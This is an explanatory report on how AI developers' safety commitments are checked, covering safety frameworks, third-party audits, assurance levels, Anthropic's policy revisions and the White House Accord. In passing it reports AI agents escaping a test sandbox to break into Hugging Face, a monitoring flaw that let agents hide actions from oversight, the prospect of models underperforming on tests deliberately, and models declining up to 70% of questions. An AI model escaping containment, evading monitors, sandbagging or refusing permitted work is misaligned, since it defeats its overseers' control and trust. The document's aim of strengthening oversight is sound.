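# Checking AI developers' safety norms: outside verification and self-regulation

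## What it means to check an AI developer's safety norms

Checking an AI developer's safety norms means finding out whether the company does what it says it does to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm, and whether that would be enough. A safety norm is any rule or standard of conduct that a developer says it follows for that purpose, such as testing a model for hacking ability before release or keeping experiments off the open internet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors write and interpret most of these norms themselves, and for the most part they also judge whether they have kept them.

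Outsiders may need a developer's own records to check its claim that it tests dangerous abilities only in sealed environments and monitors the tests. OpenAI came close to making this claim in July 2026, in a notice about how its models had broken into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks run in a "highly isolated environment", where a model can reach the network only to install software packages through an internal relay, and that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. A security specialist argued to the news site The Stack that proper monitoring would have alerted OpenAI the moment the system got out, so apparently there was no monitoring beyond a recording of the model's output. He was inferring this from the published account. OpenAI held the network logs and alert records that could settle the matter, and it did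 not answer The Stack's questions about them. Outsiders could learn more only if OpenAI gave them access, as it did later that month when it engaged two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

### Frameworks, evaluations, audits

Developers now publish their norms for the most serious risks in documents usually called safety frameworks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes them as processes for deciding when an AI system has reached a high-risk capability threshold and therefore requires particular risk assessments and safeguards. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such documents. In each, the developer set conditions for halting development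 or deployment and specified when it would test its models. Each developer said only that it intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

Most people in the field use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, the developer may train it to decline hacking requests from the general public. But a test score doesn't show that the company ran the test when it had promised to, or that anyone acted on the result.

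*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. The proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would verify specific claims, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard. (The paper uses "evaluation" for organisations as well as models.) Both jobs require "deep, secure access to non-public information", and the paper grades audits on a four-step scale according to how much confidence the findings deserve.

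Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a named standard, so it cannot happen without one. In AI, the people who might one day do the certifying lack agreed terms even for their own work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators working inside a developer should have, or for how they should report their findings.

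### Adherence, adequacy and outcome

Arguments about whether a developer is behaving safely tend to confuse three questions. Adherence is whether the company kept its norm. Adequacy is whether the norm, if kept, would hold the risk to an acceptable level. Outcome is whether anyone came to harm.

A company can fail to adhere to a safety norm without causing an accident. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, three of the four had yet to give the UK's institute the agreed access. This promise was unusually easy to check because the institute knew whether it had received access. Most safety norms are harder to check. When a company commits to running a test in-house or guarding its model files, no outsider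 automatically knows whether it has done so.

A developer can adhere to its safety norms even when those norms are inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the current median. The median framework therefore scores about 18%, so a developer could follow it completely and still miss more than four-fifths of the marks. The criteria are the assessors' own, and a developer may well dispute them. The paper's other criticism, that the commitments are often too vague for a reader to tell whether the company has kept them, is harder to dismiss. If a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards, almost anything it does will count as keeping the promise, so the vagueness both weakens the norm and makes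 adherence harder to judge.

The answer can also depend on the norm's wording. OpenAI says that its test environment gave the models no direct internet access, and that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the relay software. If the norm was "no direct access", OpenAI kept it, but the norm was inadequate because harm followed anyway. If the norm was "the environment contains the model", OpenAI broke it.

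Outcomes are easier for outsiders to see than adherence or adequacy, since victims report break-ins, but a clean record is weak evidence of adherence. A developer may skip a promised test on a model that happens to be harmless, and nobody outside will ever hear of it. Grave accidents are also rare enough that a careless company, like a careful one, would probably go a year without one. Outsiders need records of what the company did to check adherence, and to check adequacy they need a forecast of what would happen if it followed its rules and some agreed idea of how much risk is too much.

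### Who checks, and what agreement can settle

In first-party checking, the developer examines itself. In a February report on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a network of "trusted external experts" who help it find risks in its models. This was still first-party checking, because OpenAI wrote the account of what the experts did and what followed from it.

In second-party checking, the checker has a business stake in the answer and is typically a customer examining a supplier before buying. A bank might do this before building on a model. Few customers have the expertise, and Brundage and colleagues say one benefit of shared independent audits is that businesses and government agencies would no longer each have to assess frontier systems alone.

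Third-party checking is done by an organisation independent of the developer. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where this non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions. Such access matters because a company knows its own systems but has an interest in the verdict, and an outsider who is free of that interest may be unable to see enough. Publishing everything would not solve this, since some of the relevant facts would help attackers or competitors, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out.

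The label "third party" does not by itself show that an assessor is independent. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, began placing researchers inside OpenAI in November 2026 for what was described as independent assessment. The "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this looked a lot like contract work.

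Much checking relies on agreement among people rather than on outside facts. Inside a company, a committee signs off. OpenAI, for example, said it would take its review of the July break-in to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group. Companies may also review one another's tests and plans, or write common standards for the whole industry. Such consensus has some value because the people who agree know the systems better than anyone, but it is evidence of what they believe. Ten engineers who all think a test environment is sealed may have missed the same hole, which a log of outgoing traffic would reveal. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together.

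Outside auditors also depend partly on what industry insiders agree on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The company writes those policies itself, and best practice is largely what the industry has come to agree on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, too, uses a description of a safety framework that cites an industry body. An auditor with the right records can establish that a developer ran a given test on a given day but, like insiders, will mostly rely on expert opinion to judge whether it was the right test.

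Five organisations come up again and again in these arguments:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI consisted of "informal" pilots, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. In August 2026 METR announced funding commitments of around $71 million.
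- Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month project for six of its staff inside OpenAI.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits of AI developers should run. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there.
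- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding problems that developers then fixed before launch.
- The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and it publishes guidance on safety frameworks.

### From voluntary commitments to evaluators on site

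The present arrangements go back to July 2023, when the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model files, to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market. The companies meant them to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.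 AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

That autumn the British government pressed developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so that outsiders could see how they were putting voluntary commitments into practice, as the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the Emirati group G42, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the full text. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety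 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul signatories went further than those of 2023. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. A note to the text says that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not say who should do so. Under the last paragraph, each company is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it follows the framework. A company could therefore keep that commitment by saying that outsiders are not involved.

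Most of the published frameworks date from this period, and for two years outside checking consisted largely of testing models by private arrangement. That changed in the autumn of 2026, after several developers' AI systems had acted against instructions or broken out of tests over the summer. In September Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Among other things, they can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. Its signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). NDTV's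 *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in October six METR employees received office space, company hardware and broad access to internal systems at Anthropic.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research nonprofit. Critics promptly said that Altman had not delivered the "employee-like" access he promised. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. There is little dispute about who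 may see what, so the argument is about whether OpenAI adhered to the promise. The critics have the stronger case on the ordinary meaning of "employee-like", but there is no agreed definition that an auditor could apply.

People take four positions on such disputes. Some think developers understand their systems best and should govern themselves, some would rely on private third-party auditors, some want the law to require verification, and sceptics doubt that any outside check works yet. They disagree about whether facts can show that a developer broke its own norms, who sets the standard a norm must meet, what outside evaluators may see and publish, and whether an evaluator can be independent if the developer chooses or pays it. They also disagree about whether outsiders can measure safety culture (the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger when rules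 and pressure conflict) and how much we can learn about the AI industry from the record of self-regulation in other hazardous industries.

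## The case for letting developers govern themselves

The case for self-governance starts with developers' knowledge of their own models. The people who train a frontier model know how its safeguards work, which tests it has probably seen before and how it behaved in recent experiments that nobody has written up yet. A regulator or an auditor would have to learn all this from them. Proponents therefore argue that developers should write, check and revise the safety norms themselves, because anyone else would do it later and less well.

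The companies do hold much of the knowledge, but not all of it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* credits the US government with "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A developer can measure its model's knowledge of pathogens, but the size of the risk also depends on whether anyone is trying to build a weapon with that knowledge, which the developer is badly placed to know.

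Karnofsky (2024) makes a more ambitious argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment. He compares AI with nuclear power, where American regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon. An assessor would need to know which parts of the work the model could speed up, for what kind of person, and which safeguards would stop that person. The AI systems causing concern may not even exist yet. Karnofsky thought the research could easily take decades to mature. He didn't want to hold back AI for that long, or to leave it without any restrictions in the meantime.

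He proposed that companies treat safety norms as they treat software: release a rough version, notice the problems and fix them. The rough version is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model gains some dangerous ability, the company will have certain safeguards in place. Karnofsky warned that such norms would often be vague and thinly justified. He suggested that critics look instead at how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. (He was no bystander. He had begun advising Anthropic on its framework about a year after its release in September 2023, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025.)

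Some of this has gone as he hoped. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and that the frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has revised its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times in under three years. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) supports the claim that fixed rules age quickly. In October 2024, the company dropped a rule of thumb that testers should use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, because new research kept making such specifics obsolete. It also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finding that three months left its teams too little time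 to improve the tests. Those numbers might well still be in force if a legislature had written them into law.

The record is worse on open questions. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research so much that much stronger safeguards are necessary, and it redefined that threshold in February, April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were merely steady, even if it estimated that progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The number of revisions doesn't show whether the company was honestly working through a hard problem or changing the definition to avoid crossing a threshold it kept approaching.

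Supporters of self-governance also worry that outside access would leak secrets to attackers or competitors. Anthropic takes this risk seriously even with its own staff. Since July, it has promised its fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. But the same policy provides for outside reviewers to read those reports almost unredacted, under a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic evidently believes it can manage the risk of leaks when it shares the reports with a few chosen people, so the argument is stronger against wide access than against any outside access at all.

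Finally, developers have a selfish reason to police one another. If one company's model caused a disaster, voters and legislators would probably punish its careful rivals too. Operators of nuclear plants came to a similar conclusion about their own industry after the Three Mile Island accident. But this shared risk also gives developers an equal interest in keeping small accidents quiet, and a company in a hurry can still hope that the others will do the expensive work.

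### The machinery inside the companies

Self-governance in practice means committees, designated officers and reporting lines. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), for example, in-house experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and a separate internal group looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is good enough and what the company may develop or release. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose part of its board. If the company wants to go ahead mainly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

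Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic partly protects against the risk of giving one person all these roles. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can go to an executive who does not answer to the officer, or to a board member if the problem is the officer's conduct. The board receives an update on such reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

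These channels are probably the best feature of self-governance. An engineer who has read the full risk report can tell if the public version is misleading, while an outsider can't. But the channels work only if people use them and management listens, and outsiders can't see whether either happens. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it checks part of the company's adherence to the policy but not whether the policy is adequate.

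OpenAI has its own safety committees, and the large developers work together through the Frontier Model Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to comply with simulated requests for dangerous help. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than o3 did. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer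 as many as 70% of the questions.

A rival's findings are more credible than a company's report on itself, because the rival has the expertise to run such tests and no reason to be lenient. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not look at each other's records, so the exercise produced no evidence on whether either company was following its own safety norms.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that put the industry's self-governance into a common form. The heads of several other companies attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. They included Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, although both companies had joined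 the voluntary commitments of 2023.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
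- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and said they would take the steps whether or not anyone required it.

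The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, and none of the four pledges includes a duty to publish what the auditor finds. The later agreement to hire auditors by the end of 2026 set a deadline, so outsiders can at least check whether the companies met it.

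The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It is at least public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House convened the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but kept the rulebook private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies follow it.

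### A promise its author can change

The main objection to self-regulation is that a norm does not bind a company that can rewrite it whenever it likes. Anthropic provided the test case on 24 February 2026.

Until then, Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and turned the more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would "strive to advance" these but would not commit to meeting them alone.

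Its central reason was competition. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stops while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

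Anthropic also lacked clear evidence of how risky its models were. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. A promise to stop at a risk threshold is hard to keep when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Some of the safeguards that the old policy seemed to demand at higher levels may also have been beyond any single company. A RAND report that Anthropic cites calls the highest grade of security for model files "currently not possible".

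Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave the most candid reason for it. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

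"That's not how commitments work," wrote one critic in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, since a company that can change its promise at any time has not promised to pause. A commenter in the same discussion recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had told him that the policy tied the company's hands. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal, and that it was meant to prepare the ground for regulation, never to bring about a voluntary pause. He also pointed to escape clauses, and Williams and Freund confirm that there was one in a footnote. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving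 the impression of a firmer pledge.

Anthropic's reasons may well justify the change. Williams and Freund, who disliked it at first, decided on balance that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. But even if the change was wise, the critics were right that the norm wasn't binding. They had said that the pledge would last only as long as Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. According to Karnofsky, the leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he thought that stopping there would be a mistake. He argues, plausibly, that a change at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal, but because the company removed the pledge before it could apply, it was never tested.

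His point about pressure is also an argument for outside judgement, though he doesn't use it that way. The pressure existed because the same company judged whether a model had crossed the threshold and faced the consequences of that judgement. Removing the consequences relieves the pressure, but having someone else make the judgement would relieve it too, and would keep the consequences in place. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to do this kind of review. It requires a full external review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by promising to work with them, and that in the meantime it will be "grading its own homework".

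Version 3.0 does promise to delay under two conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will hold back until its own safeguards match theirs. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies' unreleased models and private precautions, which it admits it will often lack the information to judge. An outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had broken either promise. Since April the policy has also said that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it could do by discussing a pause in a single meeting.

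The accord does little to solve the competition problem that Anthropic gave as its reason. The six signatories promise controls and audits, but none promises to stop at any threshold, so a company that stopped would still do so alone.

### What developers do without a binding promise

Defenders of self-governance can fairly reply that the policy never depended on the pledge to work. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. This required many departments to work together despite other priorities. He thinks they did so because the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders backed it, more than because anyone feared a halt to training. In his experience, goals work best when they are hard but achievable, and the old policy's higher levels were so hard to meet that nobody knew how to begin.

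The goals that Anthropic now publishes with target dates offer some evidence for this. One was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its system with the bounty programmes it had run between April and September. Unlike many safety norms, the goal was specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result itself.

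Restraint has also continued since the pledge ended. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mowshowitz, who has criticised the company at length, agreed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that several of its earlier safety decisions had required substantial sacrifice.

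So a developer may hold back even when no rule requires it to, but others can't rely on it to do so. Anthropic set the standard that it was delaying to meet, and it will decide when it has met that standard. If it had chosen to delay for two weeks instead of six, nobody outside the company would have had grounds to object.

The companies that practise self-governance rarely defend it as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Karnofsky wrote that regulators might conclude from the new policy that "We can't leave this up to the companies", and added that this was true. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation that would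 require independent testing and auditing and let regulators block the training or release of a model they judged too dangerous.

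## The case for private third-party audits

Advocates of private auditing want private auditors, rather than the developer or the government, to make the judgement on safety norms. Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest version of this view in January 2026. Their paper has more than forty authors, who don't all endorse every claim in it. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such audits, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI risks. So they know the work well, but they would also benefit from more of it.

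Brundage used to run policy research at OpenAI. He launched AVERI the same month, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The institute aims to "envision, enable, and incentivize" audits of frontier developers, as Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*. It plans a few pilots to get the practice started but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

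### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues want developers to publish more, but they think disclosure isn't enough on its own, even though it would be simpler than auditing. Some details have to stay secret, and much of what a company could publish would mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret it. A published test score doesn't show how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or whether the company softened or withheld worse results.

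Outsiders will probably find it harder to check developers' safety claims in the future. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, where the public can't try them. As criminals and states misuse AI, developers will probably publish less about how their safeguards work. Future models may also do badly on tests on purpose, and outsiders who see only the answers would struggle to notice. An auditor could read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, much as an accountant does with a company's books.

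Government inspectors could in principle do the same. The paper still favors having private firms and nonprofits do most of the work, because governments find it hard to hire and keep enough specialists, and to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI oversight. It also calls for governments to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

### Why audit the company as well as the model

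An auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The system changes after the audit. The same model becomes riskier if the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
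- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm when software lets it take a long series of actions by itself.
- The company guards the wrong door. It may protect its public service well but leave the model files on weakly defended servers, and a thief who copies the files can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the first error. The break-in began in an internal OpenAI test, which an audit of only the company's public products would have missed.

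Auditors should look at a developer's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a gap in the hardware records may mean that the company has an undeclared model or has lost track of its own work. Information about governance helps an auditor judge how far to trust everything else, such as a safety report whose writer stood to gain from a favourable conclusion. Brundage made the same case for auditing organisations in an interview on a Lawfare podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

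### The four levels of assurance

Since audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state an AI Assurance Level (AAL). The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The authors give these estimates, and stress that the costs are very uncertain:

| Level | Duration | Cost | Feasible from (as estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
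| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments start soon.

A claim that a developer might make under its safety framework shows how the levels differ in practice: "No model above our risk threshold is used internally without the required safeguards." An auditor can test any model that the company hands over, but the claim is hard to verify because it also covers the models that the company doesn't hand over.

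**AAL-1.** The auditor studies one system, mostly by sending it questions and reading its answers. The company lets the auditor try several versions of the model, switch some safety filters on and off, and read the model's written reasoning. It also supplies a few internal documents, a list of key staff, and signed statements about matters the auditor can't check. The auditor takes these statements largely at face value, so a clean result means only that the auditor found no glaring problems.

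To check the claim about internal use, the auditor would test whether a model the company had named crossed the threshold, then read a description of its safeguards and interview the people in charge of them. For every other model, the auditor would have only the company's signed statement. If a research team were running a more capable model with its filters off, the auditor would have no way of knowing, and the managers who signed the statement might not know either.

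At **AAL-2**, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The company gives the auditor access to part of the model's inner workings and provides samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it allocated computing power, minutes of safety decisions and incident reports. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This is enough to catch sloppiness, or a company that reports only its favourable results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

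An auditor at this level could ask for a list of all internal models, retest some of them against the threshold and look for a record that each one's use was approved. Engineers could tell the auditor which models they work with, and the computing records might show one that isn't on the list. So the auditor has a fair chance of finding a safeguard that exists only on paper, but could miss a model that was outside the sample or that the company worked to hide.

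**AAL-3.** The audit now covers everything the company does. The lead auditor stays for years, can examine any system or decision, has full access to the models and reads internal messages about safety and security as they are written. Automatic monitoring alerts the auditor when something important changes. Someone other than the developer must pay. The auditor no longer assumes the company is honest, but does assume the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. According to the paper, conclusions at this level would very probably be true, though a determined sceptic still shouldn't rely on them when the stakes are very high.

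By accounting for the company's computing power, the auditor could look for large undeclared training runs without having to start from the company's list of models, and could watch whether the safeguards on each internal model stayed on. Someone could still defeat these checks by tampering with the monitoring or the chips, or by getting several parties to collude. The auditor could also miss small changes, such as retraining an existing model to ignore its safeguards, which may take too little computing power to stand out.

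At **AAL-4**, the top level, auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Several teams, chosen independently of one another, have access to the whole organisation and inspect its buildings at short notice. The chips produce signed evidence of what they are running, and auditors take some apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. The authors call this "treaty-grade" verification, intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

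Auditors could check the claim about internal use against signed hardware records of which models had run and with which safeguards. They could then detect even fairly small hidden systems. The remaining risks would be an unforeseen method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

Even at AAL-4, confirming the claim would show adherence, not that the threshold was in the right place.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the immediate minimum for frontier AI in general. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies at the very front, which might mean those that had released a system in the past year within three months of the best available. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when they wrote, so they were asking most of the industry to match its best existing practice. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first AAL-1 audits,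 and say that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users.

### Audits since the proposal

The clearest example of a deeper audit took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

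The auditors found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its live systems, but they hadn't verified this. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

Monitoring is the sort of safeguard a framework might require for internal use. Before the review, OpenAI could have signed an honest statement that its monitoring was in place, and an auditor at AAL-1 might well have accepted it. Two outsiders with access to the code found the gaps in three weeks. This is good evidence for the paper's claim that deeper access helps even when nobody is lying.

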